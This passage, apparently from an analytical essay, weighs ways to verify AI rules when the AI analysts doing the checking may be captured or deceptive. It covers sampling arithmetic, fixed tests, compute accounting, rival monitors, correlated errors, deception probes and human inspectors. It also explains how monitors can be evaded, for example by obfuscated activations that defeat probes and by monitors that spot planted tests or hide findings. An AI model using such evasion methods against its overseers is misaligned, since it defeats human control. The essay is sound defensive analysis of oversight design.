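Adding the risks counts some catastrophes twice. If the 20 and 50 per cent risks are independent, the total risk after capture is 60 per cent, not 70, and the limit rises to 31 per cent.

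Adding 50 points to the takeover risk for capture may be too pessimistic. If all of that risk comes from the six-step route, each of the five steps after capture must have about an 87 per cent chance of following from the one before. With a 70 per cent chance at each step, capture would add only about 17 points, and surveillance would be the safer choice up to a capture risk of just over half. A government that kept AI out of its weapons and power grid could lower the added risk further.

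The formula also treats the risk without surveillance and the chance of capture as separate, but both depend on how hard it is to align AI. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities:

- Alignment is easy. The risk without surveillance is 5 per cent, and the chance of capture is 2 per cent.
- Alignment is hard. The risk without surveillance is 35 per cent, and the chance of capture is 50 per cent.

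Surveillance raises the overall risk from 20 to about 23 per cent when each case is worked out separately, although the averages of 20 and 26 per cent would put it almost exactly at break-even. It reduces the risk a little if alignment is easy and increases it a lot if alignment is hard. People who want AI-run surveillance because they expect AI to be misaligned should expect the AI analysts to be misaligned too.

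### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out abuse by people, who could use honest AI analysts against their political opponents. If human abuse added 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, whether or not the analysts were honest, the limit for capture would fall from 26 to 19 per cent. If it added 18 points, surveillance would not be worth it even with perfectly honest analysts.

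The formula covers only the risk of catastrophe, so it leaves out the loss of liberty, which would be certain. In 80 of 100 cases, people would live under surveillance even though there would have been no catastrophe without it. People who know they are always being watched may keep unusual ideas to themselves. The loss would be enormous under a system that recorded everyone's conversations and fairly small under one that read the power meters of data centres.

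The calculation also compares AI-run surveillance with doing nothing. If human inspectors could detect half of all dangerous projects and would keep working whatever happened to the AI analysts, they alone would reduce the risk from 20 to 10 per cent. Honest AI analysts could then remove only another 8 points, and the limit for capture would fall to about 14 per cent.

Better defences could have a similar effect. Buterin wants society to put more effort into making people harder to harm ("armor the sheep") and less into finding every attacker. For airborne disease, he imagines that cleaner air could cut transmission 4-fold, rapid warning of infection 3-fold, and stronger immunity 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. If such measures reduced the risk without surveillance from 20 to 5 per cent, the limit for capture would fall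 to 8 per cent.

Kokotajlo prefers armour where feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. He thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AIs are aligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky adds in the same discussion that people seldom build defences before they need them. Buterin and Kokotajlo both still want AI development to be watched. Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced AI hardware, and Kokotajlo wants international coordination to govern advanced AI.

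### Nielsen's case for better surveillance

The 20 per cent risk in the calculation is a guess, and *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) shows why a better figure would be hard to find. Michael Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires cannot burn there, so the inhabitants have no reason to fear fire. But someone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark could set the sands alight, and the fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen has not checked the scenario with detailed calculations, but he uses it to argue that a civilisation could be in great danger without suspecting it, because people can see the danger only once they have the knowledge that makes it possible.

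Nielsen calls simple, cheap and immensely destructive methods "recipes for ruin". He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such ruin is extremely unlikely even without much stronger policing or global government. Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it isn't. Nielsen assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly, but now takes the other possibility seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive basic research should continue forever. Whether a recipe is ruinous also depends on what else exists. For example, fire does less harm in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings, which supports Buterin's emphasis on defences.

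Nielsen is extremely hesitant about the surveillance Bostrom describes and suspects there are other solutions. Still, he asks whether people could design surveillance that protected liberty. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and America's National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. He doesn't recommend any of them as a model, but he wants to know why they have been less harmful.

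He suggests "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would both suppress catastrophic risks and preserve freedom and privacy. He offers it as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if well-meaning people built all the powerful systems. If the surveillance worked, safe AI would follow.

That order is difficult if the surveillance depends on AI, because the AI analysts would have to be trustworthy before the system could make other AI safe. The plan isn't strictly circular, since the analysts might be much weaker than the AI they guarded against, but someone would still have to decide how far to trust them.

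Nielsen is more hopeful about design. He writes that there is plenty of room for improvement, because most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among people with different motives, and often face no effective competition. He has human abuse in mind, but adding oversight, divided work and competition could also help against captured AI analysts, provided that the overseers and competitors did not get their information from the same model. He is also uneasy that technical solutions like these move power towards the people who build the technology. In an AI-run surveillance system, those people would include the companies that supply the analysts, and some of those companies might also be under surveillance.

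## Which designs depend least on the AI analysts' honesty?

An agency can limit the damage from a captured AI analyst by giving it less to decide. It can record the evidence without the analyst's help, replace some of the analyst's judgements with fixed tests, or let people and other models contradict it. Each design blocks only some forms of capture, and most have been proposed but not built.

### Recording the evidence before anyone judges it

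An analyst that chooses what to measure can hide a violation by never collecting the evidence. The design that Cankaya published in June 2026, which records network traffic as hashes and later reruns random samples in a sealed room, takes away that choice. Several details make the record hard to manipulate:

- The logic of the network tap is fixed in its hardware, so nobody can reprogram it, and it treats a chatbot's reply and a file transfer alike.
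- A glass splitter sends the same hashes to the data centre's operator and to the foreign verifier. The operator recalculates them to make sure that the tap has sent out nothing else.
- The operator writes a manifest, a list of claims about what each series of hashes contains.
- An operator whose stored data are missing or don't match the hashes has failed the check.
- The machine that reruns the calculation can receive the inputs without the declared result, so it can't simply return the expected answer.

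The AI analyst comes in only after the rerun, to judge whether the use was allowed. By then it can't affect what the tap recorded or which records the verifier picked, so it has lost two of the easiest ways to withhold a report.

An analyst that omits a finding is also more likely to be caught as time passes. As long as the operator keeps the data, the verifier can demand an old record again and examine it with newer software. If an analyst cleared a forbidden training run in 2027, a different model might recognise the run in 2029. This protection fails if the first analyst helps to train or choose its successor. It may also work too slowly, because deterrence, as Cankaya notes, requires penalties to arrive in time.

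The manifest is a weak point if AI systems at the data centre help to write it. The verifier may use it to decide which files to examine, and a watched system could label a suspicious file as routine. Computers in the sealed room would detect the false label only if the verifier picked that file. The verifier should therefore choose at least part of the sample without using the manifest.

Other proposals divide the work in the same way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) presents a tap that supplies raw evidence of what AI chips did, and leaves others to determine which uses are allowed and whether the operator complied. Neither this proposal nor Cankaya's draft addresses undeclared data centres.

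Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The draft still lists basic unresolved questions, such as how to install the taps securely and power them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that serious effort could make compliance with data-centre rules verifiable within a few years. One such scheme would need special-purpose hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified.

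Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult. In the comments on Cankaya's draft, a reader argues that one unpredictable component in the software would spoil the comparison. Cankaya replies that most software for running finished models already gives repeatable results. The reader accepts this for finished models but not for training. Cankaya would start with finished models and rely on later audits of newly trained ones until better methods exist.

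### Is random sampling enough if an AI does the judging?

Random sampling can rule out large-scale cheating with few checks. The arithmetic is the same as for planted tests. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator that breaks the rules in one record out of 1,000. The total number of records hardly matters. Cankaya works out an example with 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. The operator sets aside 100 chips for zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. Those chips could produce proofs for about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If no proof failed in a day, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules.

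In a system of this size, that limit of 0.028 per cent still allows about 4.8 million requests a day, which might be plenty for a covert influence campaign.

Cankaya argues for sampling on the grounds that the verifier needs to catch a secretly cheating government only once. A reader of the draft doubts that this works when inspector agents judge whether each use is allowed, because their false alarms would give a cheating operator an excuse. Suppose the verifier examines 3,000 records a day, of which three show forbidden use, and the agents wrongly flag 1 per cent of the rest. The three real violations are then flagged alongside about 30 false ones, and the operator can blame the software for all of them. Another reader adds that a patient cheater could keep its violations at about the level of the false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore both.

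Cankaya recognises the problem and wants the two sides to agree in advance on an investigation that would attribute each anomaly to error or malice. But the draft doesn't describe how the investigation would work.

Capture makes the problem worse. If a share p of all records breaks the rules, and the analyst misses a share m of the violations it examines, the chance that n checks catch at least one violation is

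1 − (1 − p × (1 − m))ⁿ

In the example of 3,000 checks, a miss rate of 50 per cent lowers the chance of detection from 95 to 78 per cent. With a miss rate of 100 per cent, the chance is zero however many records the verifier examines. Sampling therefore protects well when a simple program can recognise the violation, such as a model that isn't on the approved list, but it can't make up for an analyst that won't report what it sees.

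A third reader points out that Cankaya considers only two groups of people who may cheat each other. An AI system could also misbehave inside the data centre of an operator that follows the rules. Its traffic would match the hashes because the calculation took place as declared. The threat of punishment might not deter the system either, since it may not care what happens after it is caught.

### Fixed tests and layers of evidence

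A fixed test is a program that applies the same rule to every case. It might search training data for a forbidden genetic sequence, or check whether a model's score on a weapons exam exceeds a limit. The program has no goals of its own, so it can't be captured, although the people or AI systems that write it might be. Both governments can read it line by line before they agree to use it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers both fixed tests and open-ended testing by people or AI agents, and notes that human testers make it harder to protect secrets. But an operator that knows the questions in a fixed test can prepare for them. For example, a developer could train a model to fail exactly the questions in a weapons exam. An AI auditor that made up new questions might detect this.

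An agency can use both fixed tests and an AI auditor without trusting the auditor much. It could let the auditor raise an alarm about a model that passed the tests, but never let it clear a model that failed them. A captured auditor could then hide only the violations that the tests miss. It could still raise false alarms about a rival's model, so somebody else would have to confirm its alarms.

The framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* shows which parts of the work need judgement. A verifier has to establish four things:

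- The chips did what the operator declared.
- The declared work complied with the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A government that wants to cheat will pick whichever of these the verifier checks least well. An AI analyst would have the most discretion when judging compliance, so a system with excellent sensors could still be only as reliable as its analyst.

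The six layers of verification give officials several ways to learn about the same violation. The third column of the table is an inference from how each layer works.

| Layer | Main weakness | What an AI analyst might do |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Researchers with small budgets have broken such features | Decide whether the logged code or data are disguised |
| Network taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Compare traffic with declarations |
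| Sensors for power and heat | Small violations can hide in the margin of error | Explain unusual readings |
| Whistleblowers | Success depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | Sort the tips |
| Interviews with staff | People may lie convincingly | Look for contradictions between accounts |
| National intelligence | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Translate and filter intercepted messages |

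These layers are largely independent as sources of evidence, but they stop being independent if the same AI analyst interprets them all. Suppose each layer has a 20 per cent chance of missing a violation. Six independent layers would all miss it about once in 16,000 cases. If one analyst with a 10 per cent chance of being captured read everything from the first three layers, and people handled the rest, all six would miss it about once in 1,200 cases. If that analyst read everything from all six layers, they would all miss it about once in ten cases.

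Keeping at least one layer free of AI is therefore worthwhile, even if that layer is slow. Whistleblower programmes are a good candidate because they need no new technology. Secure chips are much harder to obtain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million high-end chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Limits on computing power

An AI analyst has less room to mislead when the rule is about a quantity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things that inspectors can verify now or soon, including the amount of computing power, its location and its division between training and use. It also notes that only a few companies have the necessary computing power, which keeps the number of sites manageable.

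Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, or 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. The operator's declared jobs account for 285,000 chip-days, but power meter readings indicate that all the chips were busy throughout. The remaining 15,000 chip-days equal 500 chips running undeclared work all month. An official can repeat this calculation on paper. If an AI analyst misstated the total, the official could detect it by checking the electricity bill.

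The method is less exact in practice, because the verifier has to infer how hard the chips worked from power use and similar signs. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 5 per cent could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Over several months, that many chips could do what *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers large-scale work.

Limits on computing power also don't check what the work is for. Cankaya expects that tracking total computing use won't be enough to prevent secret development, because the totals show little about which models ran or what people used them for. These limits protect a principal from a captured analyst because they don't try to answer the questions that only an analyst could answer.

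These limits will also become less useful over time, because developers need fewer chips to build a model of a given ability as chips and algorithms improve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that they probably can't prevent violations indefinitely. But they could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before those models spread.

### Analysts run by rival states

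For rules that do require judgement, a treaty could let each state use its own AI analyst on the same evidence. If one analyst favoured its own side, another with the opposite interest would also be examining that evidence. In Cankaya's design, disagreement between the parties' computers triggers an investigation.

Suppose each of two analysts has an independent 20 per cent chance of being captured. A false report of compliance would require both to be captured, which would happen in only 4 per cent of cases, so it would be much less likely than with one analyst. But at least one would be captured in 36 per cent of cases, and a single captured analyst can trigger an investigation at will. The design therefore replaces some hidden failures with open disputes, which is an improvement if the states have a good way to settle them.

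Arms-control treaties offer some guidance on who should do the checking. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), an online research sprint project published by Uppsala University, counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, they did so in 53 per cent of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty carried out the inspections in 26 per cent and an existing outside body in 21 per cent.

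Institutional bodies ran only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms, but they ran 9 of the 13 that dealt with one party's challenge to another's compliance. They also had access to wider areas, while states that inspected each other tended to examine particular items in depth.

Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that credible institutions matter when relations are hostile. They recommend that governments start with direct oversight of AI laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate. The figures show what inspections the treaties provide for, but not whether those inspections worked, and 13 cases are too few to support a general rule. Still, the figures fit an arrangement in which rival analysts do the routine screening and an institution investigates when the analysts disagree.

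Cankaya's design allows for such an institution. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, suggests that a neutral third party's computer could examine an apparent violation, or a team of people could travel to the site. It describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

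Rival analysts offer little protection if both governments build them from the same freely available model. The analysts might also cooperate against both governments. Smaller states that couldn't build their own would have to trust somebody else's.

### Different models that make the same mistakes

An agency that answers to one government can imitate this rivalry by using models from different developers. This helps less if the models miss the same violations.

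Suppose monitors A and B each miss 10 per cent of violations, and the agency acts if either raises an alarm. A violation goes unreported only if both miss it:

chance that both miss = (chance that A misses) × (chance that B misses when A has missed)

| Chance that B misses what A missed | Chance that both miss | Unreported, of 1,000 violations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 30% | 3% | 30 |
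| 50% | 5% | 50 |
| 100% (the same mistakes) | 10% | 100 |

The second monitor could therefore prevent nine-tenths of the misses or none of them, and its own miss rate doesn't tell the agency which.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that models' mistakes overlap a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but large and accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become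 more capable.

The 60 per cent figure doesn't belong in the middle of the table, because it measures how often models agree when both are wrong, and the agency needs to know how often B is wrong when A is. It also comes from exam questions, which differ from data-centre logs. The finding about capable models is still a problem for an agency, which would naturally want to use the two best models available.

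The agency can plant test violations to measure how often two monitors miss the same ones. If it plants 300 and each monitor misses 30, independent monitors should both miss about three of the same violations. If they miss the same 20, the second monitor is adding little. This method works for honest errors, but two captured monitors that recognised the tests could report every planted violation and still hide the same real one.

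A second monitor also produces more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent records and their errors are independent, the two together flag almost 10 per cent. At the illustrative agency, that would be about 975,000 false alarms a day instead of 500,000. The agency could cut the false alarms to 25,000 by acting only when both monitors agree, but then either monitor could hide a violation alone, and the joint miss rate would rise to 19 per cent. A second monitor therefore protects against a silent analyst only if the agency has the capacity to investigate alarms that only one monitor raises.

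### Checking a report against the model's internal activity

An agency can also use probes to look for signs of lying in the analyst's internal activity. Researchers train a probe on answers they know to be honest or deceptive. The probe could then expose a false report even if the agency had no other evidence about the site.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested a probe with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. It caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests, but they judged that probes weren't yet good enough to be a robust defence.

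Later tests by Cooney and colleagues supported that caution. Probes did worst on models that had learned in training to hide something, and a captured analyst would probably resemble those models.

A hostile operator might also interfere with the probe. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues attacked probes designed to detect harmful behaviour. Their attacks could often reduce the detection rate from 100 per cent to zero while the harmful behaviour continued. An AI analyst reads logs the operator has written, so the operator could try a similar attack.

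An AI analyst can steer enforcement without writing a false sentence, and even a perfect lie detector would miss this. The agency would need a probe that detects the reasons behind a choice, which is harder to train because researchers rarely know a model's real reasons.

The agency also cannot use a probe on every record. If the analyst files 10 million records a day and the probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, people would have to examine 100,000 false alarms a day. Probes seem more practical as one of several tests when the agency is choosing an analyst, or as a check on the few reports that could lead to a serious penalty. The agency would need access to the model's weights, which not every supplier would grant. It should also avoid training the analyst on the probe's results, since that could teach the analyst to make its internal activity look honest even when its reports are not.

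### Should AIs watch one another?

Some advocates of AI oversight want large networks in which all the AI systems monitor one another. They compare this to an immune system, in which no single cell has to be cleverer than the infection. If one monitor turned against the network, the others could notice and isolate it. If ten monitors each had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing, at least one would notice 97 per cent of the time. AI monitors could also react much faster than people, so a network might stop problems that no human reviewer would see in time.

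Critics call plans of this kind "Godzilla strategies", after the idea of summoning Godzilla to save Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. They argue that people use an AI monitor because they can't see the problem themselves, so if the monitor fails, they won't notice the failure and can't correct it. More monitors don't help much if they all fail for the same reason, for example because a new kind of AI works differently from anything in their training. Each additional monitor is also another powerful system that may be misaligned.

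One design gives the monitor almost no power. If it can only signal that another AI should be shut off, it can't do much harm of its own. When it fails, people are no worse off than they would be without it. Engineers already build reliable data storage from unreliable parts, because each part can reveal errors in the others.

Critics answer that the comparison with storage is misleading. Engineers have a precise theory of how errors in stored data arise and how much duplication is needed to correct them, but no such theory exists for misaligned AI. Both sides accept that people may also overestimate the protection and take greater risks as a result.

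The reply works for a monitor that an agency adds to an already adequate system, but not for an AI analyst that reads nearly all the evidence, because officials have given up other ways of learning what is going on. A shut-off signal can also do harm in a surveillance system, since an analyst that could use one to close any data centre could direct enforcement at its rivals without having to write a report. The signal should go to a person, or at most cause a short pause that ends unless a person extends it.

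### Human inspectors, whistleblowers and human capture

An AI analyst can gain less from a false accusation if it cannot impose penalties itself. In nuclear inspection, for example, the IAEA investigates but mainly refers apparent violations to governments, which decide what to do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* urges caution about technology that both detects and punishes, such as chips that refuse to run forbidden work, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. For ambiguous evidence, it describes steps that start with a request for clarification and can lead to a focused investigation, a temporary pause or a partial penalty.

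Human inspectors who visit the site before any penalty would expose most invented violations. They would be less effective against an analyst that sends them only to its rivals' sites, so they should choose some of the sites themselves. Waiting for an inspection delays the penalty, which could let a dangerous training run finish. Inspectors also can't follow up on a report that the analyst never sent.

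Whistleblowers can help when an AI analyst withholds a report, because they don't depend on the analyst. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so they can recognise false claims. Inspectors would regularly meet these employees in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. A whistleblower programme could also offer anonymity and financial rewards.

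A whistleblower programme works better when many people know about the project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini named 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 per cent. If AI did most of the work and only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18 per cent. A government that wanted to cheat would also choose those 20 for their loyalty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of requiring AIs that do engineering work to report violations too, but the principal would then depend on the AIs' honesty again.

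Replacing AI with people also brings back human capture. Operators can bribe inspectors, governments can threaten them, and a political faction can appoint its friends. The pollution auditors in Gujarat filed false reports, and random assignment was one of the reforms that made their successors more honest. Cankaya suggests teams of inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch each other. Better lie detectors might help in interviews, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

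Capture usually spreads less easily among human inspectors than among copies of an AI analyst. An operator that bribes an inspector gains only that person, who may change his mind, retire or confess. If an agency runs 10,000 copies of one AI analyst and that model is captured, every site may be affected on the same day. People are therefore most useful for tasks where a single failure would otherwise affect the whole system, such as choosing the model, planting the tests and deciding when to replace the model.
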